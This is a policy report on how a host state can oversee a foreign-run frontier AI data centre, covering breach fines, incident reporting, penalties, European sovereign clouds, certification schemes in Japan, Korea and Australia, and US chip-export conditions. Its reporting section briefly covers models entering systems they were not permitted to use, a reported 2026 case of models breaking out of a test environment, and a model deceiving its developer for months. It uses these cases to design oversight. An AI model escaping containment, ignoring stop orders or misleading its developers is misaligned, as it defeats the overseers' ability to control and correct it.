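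Marlink's case began in May 2024, when the company notified the Justice Department that it intended to give several foreign employees access to American records. The department looked into the request and concluded that Marlink had already given some foreign employees access without notifying it in time. Investigators eventually found that 303 foreign employees had access and that Marlink hadn't submitted 186 of them for vetting, as the FCC's *In the Matter of Marlink, Inc* (2026) recounts. The cause was an inadequate manual screening process. The department later approved all 186, so the breach may have done no harm, but until they were vetted, no one could rule out that one of them was a spy. Marlink paid $175,000 in January 2026 and accepted a three-year compliance plan.

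In a 2007 letter, China Telecom promised to take all practicable measures to keep unauthorised people out of American records, and to tell officials about material changes to its services. In 2020 Team Telecom concluded that the company had broken both promises, according to Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom Advice to FCC to Bar China Telecom From US* (2020). Team Telecom also accused the company of giving officials inaccurate information about where it stored American records. The FCC revoked the company's licence in 2021, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year.

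China Telecom's broken promises were only one of the government's reasons for seeking to revoke its licence. Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Revoke China Telecom's Authorizations* also lists the company's exposure to Chinese government control and growing concern about Chinese cyberattacks. The FCC probably wouldn't have revoked a British company's licence for the same breaches.

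### How small the fines were

T-Mobile's record fine was less than seven hours of its revenue, which is around $80 billion a year. Liberty's fine was about twelve minutes of its revenue, which is roughly $4.5 billion a year. Marlink paid about $940 for each employee it had failed to submit for vetting. Skipping the approval process can cost more than breaking an agreement afterwards. In 2024, two companies that had connected undersea cables to the United States without Team Telecom's review each paid $1 million, according to the FCC (2024).

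These sums were small partly because officials chose to keep them small. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the new CFIUS maximum as $5 million per violation. The old limit for a false statement was $250,000, so a company that made five of them in 2024 paid $1.25 million. But when a company breaches a mitigation agreement, CFIUS can fine it up to the value of the original deal if that is higher. The Sprint merger was worth about $26 billion, so T-Mobile's fine was far below the limit.

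The FCC's position is less secure. When the agency settled with Marlink, the Supreme Court was about to consider the FCC's power to impose fines. A host should put its own power to fine in a clear statute before it needs to use that power.

A breach can have consequences beyond a fine. T-Mobile suffered bad publicity, and Marlink has to appoint a senior compliance officer, retrain staff every year and file four further reports. For a small company these burdens may well matter more than a $175,000 fine, but a frontier AI developer would barely notice them.

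### What AI companies should have to report

The host should list the events that matter most and say who must report them. The deadlines below are suggestions for the 300-megawatt site.

| Event | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody copies model weights without permission | Both companies | Information that reasonably suggests it | 24 hours |
| A model enters systems it had no permission to use, or keeps running after an order to stop | Developer | The first log entry or staff report | 24 hours, or at once if it is still happening |
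| A new model passes the agreed capability threshold | Developer | The test result | 3 days, and at least 30 days before release |
| A different tenant takes over part of the site | Hyperscaler | The plan to lease | 60 days before the tenant gets access |

A theft of weights needs the shortest reporting deadline because the thief can make more copies within hours. The host may be able to help trace the theft or warn companies that an attacker could target with the stolen model, but it can do little with a report that arrives after seven weeks. The developer should also report thefts from its sites in other countries, because the thief would have the same model. Liberty's mistake is a good reason to make both companies report separately, even if the second company only confirms the first one's report.

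Loss of control is harder to define, so the table uses events that an engineer can observe. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. That event alone would have been enough to require a report, and the developer could have explained later why the models did it.

These definitions will miss some cases. A model could mislead its developer for months without entering a forbidden system, and no obvious event would start the reporting period. The host could require the developer to report any such deception its researchers find, but it would have to accept that the developer might not notice.

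The capability threshold should be defined by named tests, such as completing a simulated attack on a company's network without help, because "significantly more capable" would be too vague to enforce. The agreement must also specify when the developer has to run these tests, since a test that is never run can't trigger a report.

Too many reports would also be a problem. Attackers probe large networks constantly, and models often do small things their users didn't ask for. If every failed login produced a report, the host's forty inspectors would soon stop reading them. Minor events could instead go into a monthly log, which inspectors would compare with the site's own records. At Marlink, a similar comparison of the list of people with access against the list the department had approved would have found the missing 186 names in an afternoon.

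The host also has to give developers a reason to report their own violations. Costello says that most CFIUS violations come to light because companies report them, and that the government is often forgiving the first time. But Morgan Lewis reads the Marlink case as a warning that routine notices can expose a company to investigation. Developers will report less if they expect to be punished for every violation they disclose. The host could promise not to fine a developer for an accidental breach that it reports on time and repairs, and keep the heaviest penalties for concealment.

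### Penalties that a frontier developer would notice

A developer that earns $50 billion a year would make back a $5 million fine in less than an hour, and T-Mobile's $60 million fine in about ten and a half hours.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of discovery. If hiding a theft of model weights saved the developer a $200 million contract, and the host had a one-in-five chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion, or 2 per cent of the developer's revenue, to make reporting cheaper. A maximum fine set as a percentage of worldwide revenue could reach that level and would grow with the company. If better inspection raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine above $400 million would be enough.

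Collecting a penalty could be difficult. The developer's local subsidiary may own little of value, because the chips belong to the hyperscaler. The host should get a guarantee from the American parent before the lease begins, or a large deposit that it can draw on without going to an American court.

Suspension would cost the developer more than most fines, but it is a poorly targeted punishment. Halting the whole site for 30 days would waste about $75 million in idle chips under the earlier assumptions, and part of that loss might fall on a hyperscaler that had done nothing wrong. Hospitals would also suffer. Suspension makes more sense as a way to stop harm in progress, such as model weights leaving the site, and the host should be able to use it for that purpose even if nobody is at fault.

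Withdrawing approval is the most serious penalty and the hardest to threaten credibly. The FCC could remove China Telecom because American customers had plenty of other carriers. A middle power that expelled the developer might be left with a half-empty data centre, and both sides would know it. Expulsion can also be slow if the company resists, as in the Jupiter Systems case. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that the Justice Department sued in February 2026, seven months after the order to sell, and called the case the first of its kind. The threat of expulsion is probably credible only against a developer that has repeatedly deceived the host.

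A temporary ban on loading new models would be easier to carry out. If the developer concealed a theft, the host state could bar it from loading any new model onto the site's chips for 90 days. The hospitals would keep the models they already use, while other customers might start moving to competitors with newer ones. For a company that releases a model every few months, the ban could do more harm than a fine. It would work better if several host states applied it together, because customers could otherwise use a data centre abroad.

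The host can also hold individual executives accountable. Marlink's compliance officer must certify its reports under penalty of perjury, a threat that doesn't weaken as the company grows. For the 300-megawatt site, a senior executive at the developer's headquarters with access to the incident records should sign the reports, since a local manager might unknowingly sign a false one.

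## European sovereign clouds and local joint ventures

Fines and bans are designed for a developer that chooses to break its agreement. But a developer might have no choice, if a US court orders it to hand over data or the White House tells it to stop serving foreigners. European governments have worked on this problem for years with ordinary cloud computing. They want American cloud technology for medical records and tax systems, but they don't want the US government to be able to read the files or shut the systems down.

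ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), the annual report of the French cybersecurity agency, lists the reach of foreign law and a technology cut-off as separate risks. France addresses both with its SecNumCloud standard, which covers who owns a cloud provider as well as how it runs its servers.

### How far US legal orders reach

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires a cloud provider that receives a valid American order to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if its servers are abroad. Microsoft could therefore be required to hand over a French hospital's files stored in its Paris data centre, though it could contest the order in court.

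In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. He said he couldn't, but that such a transfer had never happened. He added that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded and tries to redirect them to the customer.

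Amazon makes a similar defense. It says that since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. It also points out that the CLOUD Act can apply to European providers that do business in the United States.

Judging from these records, such orders seem to be rare. That should reassure a local government, but a defence ministry has to plan for a crisis in which the US government badly wants the ministry's files.

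Customers can lose access to a cloud service even if no one reads their data. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who was under US sanctions, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was a clearer case. According to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, the withdrawal came nine days after the European Commission proposed a law on cloud sovereignty, and did more to advance that cause than any official communication could have.

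### What SecNumCloud requires

The current version of the standard, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), added the protections against foreign law. Suppose a French hospital stores patient records with a qualified provider that uses American software. The main technical rules work like this:

- The records stay in the EU, as do technical data such as activity logs, and the provider's administrators work from there.
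- The provider encrypts the records and keeps the keys in protected hardware or software. The certificates that vouch for its systems must come from an authority in an EU country.
- Updates from the American supplier arrive in an isolated zone, where the provider checks that they are genuine and harmless, and can delete them.
- Billing details and error logs leave through another isolated zone, where the provider can remove confidential information.
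- If an engineer who hasn't passed the provider's background checks needs to repair something remotely, a vetted person watches in real time and can block any action.

The ownership rules require the provider to have its headquarters in the EU. No company from outside the EU may hold more than 24 per cent of its shares or votes, and such companies together may hold no more than 39 per cent. They can't have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board. Google could therefore own 24 per cent of a provider and another American company 15 per cent, but neither could block a decision.

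France needs both the technical and the ownership rules in SecNumCloud. With the technical rules alone, an American parent company could order its French subsidiary to change the system and copy the records. If France had only the ownership rules, a wholly French provider might install an American update that secretly sent the records abroad. Under SecNumCloud, the American supplier can still receive a US order but should have no technical means of obeying it.

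The ownership rules don't stop a French provider from opening an American branch, which might expose it to US orders. But the provider must assess the risk that foreign law will reach its customers' data and share that assessment with customers who ask.

SecNumCloud also requires "operating autonomy". If the provider relies on a foreign supplier that isn't itself qualified, it must be able to keep its service running with its own skills or with services available from at least two other companies.

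In *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, LSTI, a firm that certifies providers, describes an official grid of minimum checks for each requirement. ANSSI makes the final decision on qualification. In one such decision, ANSSI (2025) attests that a service offers protection from non-European law, makes the qualification conditional on the provider keeping its commitments, and limits it to three years. Customers must let the agency audit the service, and they can leave without penalty if the provider loses its qualification.

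### Three local operators and one American subsidiary

S3NS runs Google's cloud technology in France. Thales, the French defence and technology group, describes S3NS as a French company "entirely controlled by Thales" in *S3NS Announces SecNumCloud Qualification for PREMI3NS, its Trusted Cloud Offering*. PREMI3NS received the SecNumCloud qualification on 17 December 2025. It met 276 requirements to qualify, according to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026). S3NS intercepts, quarantines and tests Google's updates before installing them, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Google Cloud describes the system as physically separate from its global cloud and offers a preview version in Germany.

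Bleu does the same job for Microsoft's Azure cloud and office software. The consultancy Capgemini and the telecoms company Orange each own half of it, according to the European Commission's merger decision. The decision limits Bleu's market to French public bodies and companies the state has designated as vital or essential. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* reported that Orange expected Bleu to qualify in the first half of 2026. In June 2026 the software company Abilian, which publishes unofficial sovereignty scores for cloud services, still listed Bleu as working towards qualification.

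The software company SAP owns Delos, which it set up to run Microsoft's cloud and office software for public authorities in Germany. German staff operate the service, and Microsoft supplies the technology.

Amazon chose to keep ownership of its AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which it opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026 under a German parent company with three German subsidiaries. Amazon's *Built, operated, controlled, and secured in Europe* says that these companies will own and run the infrastructure and hold the root certificates that systems use to verify that they are connected to the real service. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* reports that the operating staff are based in the EU and that Amazon plans to shift gradually to employing only EU citizens in these roles.

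| | S3NS | Bleu | Delos | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | Thales | Capgemini and Orange | SAP | Amazon |
| Who holds the keys? | S3NS or the customer | Bleu or the customer | Delos or the customer | Amazon's European companies or the customer |
| Who installs updates? | S3NS, after testing them | Bleu, after testing them | Delos, after checking them | Amazon's European staff |
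| What if the US supplier withdraws? | It can run for a time on its licensed copy | Microsoft has promised access to stored code | The same promise applies | European staff have a copy of the code, but Amazon still owns the business |

Amazon's version offers the least protection against a US order. The managing directors must follow European law, and customers who hold their own encryption keys may be safe even if Amazon hands over their encrypted files. But a US court could find that Amazon controls data held by a company it wholly owns. The advisory board does little to change this. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the board independent and says it has a legal duty to act in the European cloud's best interest, but according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*, three of its five members are Amazon employees.

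### If the American supplier leaves

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court ever made it suspend services. It named Bleu and Delos as partners in these plans. Abilian thinks S3NS could run on its licensed copy of Google's software while it looked for an alternative.

Cloud software needs constant fixes because attackers keep finding flaws in it. A local operator would have to fix flaws in millions of lines of code that it didn't write, and even Huawei struggled to remove old flaws from its own products. A few hundred engineers in Paris might keep a copy of Google's cloud secure for months without Google's updates, but probably not for years.

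French politicians disagree about whether this is good enough. In a written question to the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, one MP argued that Bleu and S3NS look French but still depend on American technology. The government had earlier told the Assemblée that S3NS would have to meet every requirement, like any other applicant, and S3NS has since done so. But the MP is right that both still depend on American technology. SecNumCloud protects the hospital's records well, but it protects much less well against a supplier that stops sending updates.

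### The dispute over an EU-wide certificate

The EU has been trying since 2019 to create a single security certificate for cloud services. Scalingo, a French cloud company, says that ANSSI long pushed for the certificate to follow SecNumCloud's rules. Drafts from 2022 and 2023 included limits on foreign control at the certificate's highest level. The Netherlands, Ireland and several other countries objected that these limits would shut out American providers and raise costs without improving security. A draft of March 2024 dropped the limits, which disappointed France, and the scheme stalled.

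Both sides had reasonable arguments. A certificate for technical security shouldn't depend on the nationality of a company's shareholders, since a French company can run its servers badly. But a government worried that a provider is subject to foreign law needs to know who owns it, however well its systems are engineered.

The Commission has since brought ownership into the rules on public procurement. In October 2025 it published a framework for scoring the sovereignty of cloud services in its own tenders on levels from 0 to 4. Abilian's unofficial scoring on this scale gives S3NS the top level for operating under EU law, but only level 2 for exposure to foreign law.

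A broader law followed in June 2026. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is a proposal to expand Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers. It would create four assurance levels for cloud services used by public bodies. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria:

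| Level | Can a foreign company control the provider? | Main rule for foreign software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No special audit |
| 2 | Yes, if safeguards prevent it from reaching data or disrupting the service | Audits of security-relevant source code, and a plan for replacing the supplier |
| 3 | No, unless the Commission allows an exception | The same as level 2 |
| 4 | No | No foreign company may control how the software develops |

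S3NS could plausibly reach level 3, but probably not level 4 while Google decides how the software develops. Amazon's European cloud would probably aim for level 2, where it would have to show that its American owner can't force it to apply US sanctions that European law doesn't recognise. It's hard to see how a wholly owned subsidiary could prove that in advance.

Public bodies would choose a level after assessing the risks of each activity. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) adds that the Commission could later set levels for particular activities and require some private companies to make similar assessments.

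*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents a technology trade association's objections to the law. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the law would probably preserve the status quo because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security risk. This second criticism seems stronger, because a ministry that likes its current American provider could conclude that its work needs only level 1 or 2.

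The proposal was still going through the EU's legislative process in November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament want the proposal to increase European control and help local technology companies grow. The security certification scheme also did not exist yet. The June proposal describes it as "to be established" and relies on national certificates until then, so SecNumCloud remains important.

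### Frontier models on sovereign clouds

SecNumCloud and the assurance levels were written mainly for data and ordinary software, and the clouds that follow them have been slow to offer AI services. In March 2026 Patience found that S3NS planned to add the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, over the following 18 months but did not yet offer them. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the new law might push public bodies towards certified providers that can't handle serious AI work.

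Delos had the most ambitious plan. In September 2025, OpenAI and SAP announced that Delos would offer OpenAI's technology to the German public sector from 2026, and SAP planned to expand it to 4,000 AI chips. That is enough to serve many civil servants but far too few for frontier training. Under the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 290 days on 4,000 chips and about eight days at the 300-megawatt site.

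A local operator can in principle serve a frontier model, but none of these four clouds was designed to train one. SecNumCloud's rule on remote repairs shows why they would be poorly suited to training. Suppose 50 engineers at the developer's headquarters are connected to a training run at any moment and each needs a local supervisor. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so the operator would need 250 supervisors, compared with the 40 inspectors proposed for the whole site. Few of the 250 would understand what they were watching. The developer could have its engineers vetted instead, but they would then work unsupervised.

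The proposed EU levels also leave out hardware. A European operator could meet every criterion at level 4 and still depend on American chips, which the US government can put under export controls.

### Would a developer hand over its weights?

The host of the 300-megawatt site could ask for an arrangement like S3NS. A local company would run the inference half of the site under licence, and the American developer would supply the models. The local company would need a copy of the weights on its own servers.

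Developers already accept something close to this. They store weights with hyperscalers, and since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on servers in a customer's own building, even without an internet connection. But Google designed those servers and uses protected hardware to stop customers from copying the model. A developer would be much more reluctant to give a small foreign company the weights as an ordinary file that anyone there could copy to a drive.

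Encryption would help protect a model's weights from the local operator, since chips with a protected area can decrypt and run the model without showing the operator the weights. But someone still has to hold the decryption key. If the developer holds it, the US government can order the developer to withhold it the next time the servers restart, which would stop service to customers such as hospitals. If the local operator holds it, the developer has to trust that company not to misuse it.

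A neutral escrow agent could hold a spare key and release it only to the approved chips, if the developer withdrew for reasons listed in the agreement. Microsoft's store of code in Switzerland is a similar idea. The US government might forbid the escrow under its export rules, so the host would need American consent before relying on the spare key.

If the host did get such a key, it could keep a model running more easily than a cloud. Weights don't wear out, so a dosing model that passed its test in January would give equally good answers in June, at least until medical advice changed. The software around the model would still need security fixes, and customers would eventually want a newer model.

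### The developer's view of misuse

SecNumCloud would also create a safety problem if a host copied it without changes. Its rules prevent a foreign supplier from seeing customers' data. A hospital wants that protection, but frontier developers catch dangerous users partly by looking at their requests. Anthropic would not have seen the spying campaign it detected in September 2025 if the campaign had run on a sealed local cloud.

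The local operator would have to do this job, using the developer's detection software and its own trained staff. It could remove customers' details from a description of an attack and send it to the developer through the same kind of checkpoint that S3NS must use for error logs. The agreement should set a deadline for the operator to suspend a suspicious account, because a company whose main promise is confidentiality might hesitate to investigate its customers.

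Apart from this, the European schemes contain little about safety. SecNumCloud requires checks that updates do not harm the security of the system, and a more general clause requires the service to respect fundamental rights. The proposed EU criteria, at level 2 and above, prevent foreign companies from training AI on customers' data, but they contain no test of how a model behaves. The EU regulates the safety of general-purpose models separately, through its AI Act.

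The host could still have the local operator quarantine each new model, as S3NS does with Google's updates, until the inspectors have run the dosing test and approved it.

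## Certification before entry: Japan, Korea, Australia and others

France's SecNumCloud is one of many schemes under which a cloud provider must be certified before it can sell to the government. Japan and Australia have certified large American providers, while Korea has kept them out of most government work without formally banning anyone. If a host country could turn its conditions for AI data centres into a certificate, it wouldn't have to negotiate with each company separately.

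### How certification works

Suppose an American company wants to sell payroll software to a Japanese ministry. The Japanese government has published the security controls it expects, such as rules on who can open an administrator account. The company pays an approved audit firm to check its service against these controls. If officials accept the results, they add the service to a public list, and the ministry can buy it. The company repeats the audit about once a year to stay on the list.

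Certification doesn't require an official to decide whether a foreign company or its home country is a threat. The company's Japanese competitors face the same rules, and it can read them before spending any money. Certification therefore tends to cause less diplomatic friction than a negotiated agreement.

But a standard written for hundreds of services can't go into much detail about any one of them. The agreement with Nippon Steel names the city where US Steel must keep its headquarters, and no general standard would do that. And because the government's power comes mainly from being a customer, a developer that sells nothing to ministries can usually ignore the scheme.

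### Japan's open list

Japan's scheme is the Information system Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP). According to the Japanese company TIMEWELL, it started in June 2020 and had 77 services on its list five years later. Salesforce's *ISMAP* says government agencies must choose their cloud services from this list. The Digital Agency's *Updated ISMAP cloud service list, etc* (2026) announced the latest update on 31 August.

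American companies have had little trouble getting their services certified in Japan. Amazon and Google were in the first batch in 2021. Salesforce also has certified services, including Heroku, which runs on Amazon's infrastructure. Heroku needs separate certification because Japan certifies individual services rather than companies. A hyperscaler could therefore get the AI service it sells to ministries certified and leave out the training chips in the next data hall.

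ISMAP also has few requirements about where data is held. TIMEWELL searched all 45 pages of the control standard and found no mention of "Japan" or of moving data across borders. A provider must tell customers which countries their data may be held in and assess the risk that foreign law will apply to it. The ministry can then decide whether to accept that risk. This places little burden on anyone, but it doesn't prevent an American court from ordering a provider to hand over data.

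### Korea's three tiers

The Korea Internet and Security Agency created the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) in 2016, and a 2022 revision of the country's cloud law made it compulsory for providers that sell to public bodies. Assessors check security policies, physical protection, access controls and the separation of customers' data. Hwawoo's *클라우드컴퓨팅서비스보안인증제도(CSAP)*, a newsletter from September 2024, counted 114 certificates in force. An infrastructure certificate normally lasts five years, with annual follow-up checks.

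Since 2023 the scheme has had three tiers. A public university's course catalogue could go on a low-tier service, but its student records couldn't, because they contain personal information. BSA's *Updated Concerns Regarding Korea’s Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP)* (2026), a letter from the American software lobby to US trade officials, complains that most public systems therefore fall into the upper two tiers. It objects to four requirements:

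- Public bodies' systems must run on hardware separate from other customers'.
- The provider must use encryption methods developed in Korea.
- All the data must stay in Korea.
- The staff who run the service must work there.

All of these except the first apply at the low tier. By February 2026 three American providers had certificates, all for the low tier. The US government's annual report on trade barriers found that no foreign provider had reached the middle tier, according to Michael Geist (2026).

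BSA represents companies that want the business, and its claim that these rules do little for security is too sweeping, because Korean investigators can question staff in Korea much more easily than staff in the United States. BSA's case against requiring Korean encryption is stronger, since the international alternatives are at least as well studied.

The 2026 US trade report has a new section on AI infrastructure, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. The section criticises a May 2025 tender for high-performance chips and cloud services that Korea had limited to Korean companies. A ministry official told the same newspaper that there were "specific circumstances" behind the restriction (*[Reporter’s Notebook] What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers*).

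A published standard can still strain relations with other countries. If foreign companies can meet it only by rebuilding their business, their governments will treat it as a trade barrier, even though the rules are the same for everyone.

### Korea loosens the rules

Until now a provider has needed a CSAP certificate and then a separate review by the National Intelligence Service, Korea's spy agency. In April 2026 the government announced that the agency would run a single check instead, as Digital Today reported. The new system takes full effect in the second half of 2027, and existing certificates will stay valid until they expire. A committee of officials recommended by the science ministry and experts from industry, academia and research will review whether the results are fair.

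The spy agency's draft rules would mostly make the scheme less protectionist, although BSA had warned in February that putting the agency in charge would make it more so. 최 (2026), in *[단독]국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다*, attributes the change to the trade dispute with the United States and to growing demand for AI. Under the draft, a provider must still keep government data on separate machines in Korea, but it could run its control systems (which create servers, manage accounts and set network rules) from abroad. The agency also plans to accept internationally certified security products and standard encryption from the second half of 2027, according to 방 (2026), in *국정원, 보안 제품 국가·공공기관 납품 문호 확대*.

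Korean cloud companies object that they spent heavily to meet the old rules and now face competitors that didn't. One of them also says in 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공공 클라우드 외산 문턱 낮아지나…국내업계 "역차별 없어야* that if a fault starts in a control system abroad, Korean officials may not be able to investigate it as they would at home.

The 300-megawatt site would have the same weakness if the developer's headquarters ran it remotely. A host that copied the Korean draft should also require a live copy of the control systems' records on its own territory.

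Edaily's *GPU까지 물리분리?* (2026) covers another dispute over whether providers must set aside separate AI chips for government work. Suppose ministries need 1,000 chips at busy times but use only 300 on average. At the earlier estimate of $30,000 a chip over five years, the 700 chips idle on average would cost about $4.2 million a year. That cost may be reasonable for intelligence files, but it's hard to justify for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits.

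### Ownership conditions in Australia

Australia's Hosting Certification Framework, introduced in 2021, addresses the risk that a data centre's ownership will change after the government has started using it. Such a change happened in 2016, when Chinese investors bought 49 per cent of the parent company of Global Switch, whose Sydney data centre held defence files. The Defence Department then began a long and costly move out of the centre.

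The framework covers both data-centre owners and cloud companies that host sensitive government data. At the higher level, "strategic", a provider must let the government set conditions on its ownership and control. At the lower level, "assured", it accepts financial terms that protect the government from the cost of moving out if control changes. Amazon and Microsoft both qualified as strategic providers despite being American-owned.

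This is a hybrid, because the provider earns a certificate partly by making the kind of promise found in a mitigation agreement. It would suit the hyperscaler at the 300-megawatt site well, because the host could accept the company's present owner without dispute and still have a say over the next one.

### RAND's comparison

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways for the US government to improve security at AI developers, drawing on seven American schemes for sectors such as chemicals, nuclear power and health care.

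| Approach | Who must comply | Expected security | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | Developers that want government customers | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

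Japan, Korea and Australia mostly use the second approach. Its weakness is that developers will give up the contracts if the government demands too much. This would be a serious problem for a middle power, whose ministries might account for a tiny share of a frontier developer's sales.

The study found too little public data to show which approach produces the best security, so its ratings are informed judgements. Its individual cases are more useful. The US Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own security, and a 2019 audit found that some lacked basics such as a second login step. FedRAMP, the US scheme for certifying cloud providers, had such long delays that some agencies used uncertified services. Officials went more than a decade without revising the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. A host therefore needs enough independent assessors to avoid a queue, and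 a deadline for revising the standard.

### Could a host certify every large data centre?

A host could require a certificate for any data centre above, say, 50 megawatts, whether or not it had government customers. Korea is doing something similar through a general security and privacy certificate called ISMS-P. According to Shin & Kim, data-centre operators will fall into the strictest of three new tiers. Assessors will visit the site and try to break into its systems, and an operator can lose its certificate for serious faults. Digital Today reports that the government planned to start closer monitoring in the second half of 2026 and introduce the tiers in 2027.

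A size threshold is easy to check, but an operator could avoid it by building six 49-megawatt data centres next to each other. The rule should count neighbouring sites as one if they share an owner, a tenant or a fast network link.

The host could separately require a certificate from any developer that trains large models there. In the strictest version of Mitch and colleagues' plan, the top tier starts at 10^26 operations, which the 300-megawatt site could easily reach. Developers in that tier would write a security plan and face the strictest checks. The most serious violations would bring fines of $10 million or more, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixed the problem. To protect smaller firms, Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at around 2 per cent of annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the cap would be $1 billion, which is only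 just enough to discourage it from hiding a theft in the earlier example.

An approved assessor could examine the developer's American headquarters as well as the site, and several host states could accept the same certificate. This would cost the developer far less than a separate inspection by each state. The arrangement would also bind a new tenant automatically.

The claim that everyone faces the same rules is less convincing in a country with one frontier developer. If the standard applies to only one company, that company will probably help write it and will complain to Washington if it dislikes the result. The host could make the rule more credible by basing it on international standards and adopting it before choosing a developer.

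### When the model changes faster than the certificate

A certificate describes a system as it was when assessors examined it. In *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) criticises the country's existing security checks as static and one-off. It adds that reported security incidents rose from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025, though many factors besides weak certification could explain the increase.

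Frequent updates make the problem much worse for AI. In Mitch and colleagues' plan for government suppliers, an authorisation might last two years, with a reassessment after each major model update. A developer that releases four major updates a year would need eight reassessments. If each took three months, the developer would always be under reassessment. Smaller updates every two weeks would add about 50 more changes, and the developer would have a strong incentive to classify large updates as small.

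The host could avoid most of this by certifying only what changes slowly, such as the building, the access controls and the developer's procedures, and by testing each model separately.

| Change at the site | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| The developer loads a new model | None, but the model must pass its own tests before customers use it |
| Headquarters gets a new way to reach the weights remotely | Assessors must check the connection before anyone uses it |
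| A second developer leases half the chips | The newcomer needs its own certificate first |
| The hyperscaler sells the building | The certificate lapses unless the host approves the buyer |

Assessors would still need to know whether the developer follows its procedures for the small updates. They could pick some of these updates at random and ask for the test records. If the developer had skipped the tests for five of 50 updates, checking 20 would catch at least one of the five about 93 per cent of the time.

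Korea may end up with cloud certification and AI safety evaluation in one agency. The intelligence service that will certify cloud providers also evaluates AI safety, and it plans to extend that work from language models to agents, according to 방 (2026), in *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축*. Combining the two jobs would make it easier to connect a model's test results to the data centre that runs it. But a spy agency is a poor choice to publish how often a model gets drug doses wrong, so the host should leave that test to a health regulator.

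Outdated rules can also block something useful. Korean financial companies must keep their internal networks separate from outside ones, which makes it hard for them to use frontier models to find their own weaknesses. In September 2026 the Financial Services Commission widened a temporary exemption for this purpose (*Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026). A host should include the power to grant such exemptions in its standard from the start, with an expiry date on each one.

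## Conditions the United States attaches to AI compute abroad

When a host country writes its own standard for data centres, the chips inside them may already be subject to US conditions. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and the US government can block their export. It has offered chips to foreign data centres that restrict their customers, tighten their security and agree to American inspections.

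The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips. Suppose an operator in a country where BIS requires a licence wants 10,000 Nvidia chips. BIS can let the exporter ship them on condition that the operator turns away certain customers and reports how it uses the chips. These duties are much like those in a mitigation agreement, even though the operator isn't buying an American company and may never hold American data. The operator accepts them because it can't easily get comparable chips elsewhere.

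The United States also attaches conditions to chip sales to China. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, Chinese buyers must screen their customers to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the maker ships for use in the United States.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose links to China worried American officials. The two companies backed the deal with an intergovernmental assurance agreement, a binding set of security commitments that they worked out with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president also joined G42's board. The companies announced the agreement but did not publish its text.

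Microsoft's investment in G42 didn't guarantee a supply of chips. Transformer, an AI news outlet, reported in late 2024 that by mid-September Microsoft still lacked export licences for some of the components it needed. G42 said that it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers and wouldn't do business with any company on the US export control list. The US government was getting concessions before it had granted all the licences, just as CFIUS negotiates conditions before approving a deal.

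Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips (an older Nvidia model) in the United Arab Emirates under the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had since licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more.

### The programme for trusted data centres

BIS turned this kind of bargaining into a formal programme in October 2024. Once it approves a data centre as a "validated end user", exporters can send chips there without a new licence for each order. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant must describe:

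- its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it to name them
- its dealings with companies on American sanctions and export control lists
- its physical security, its network security and the rules on which employees have access
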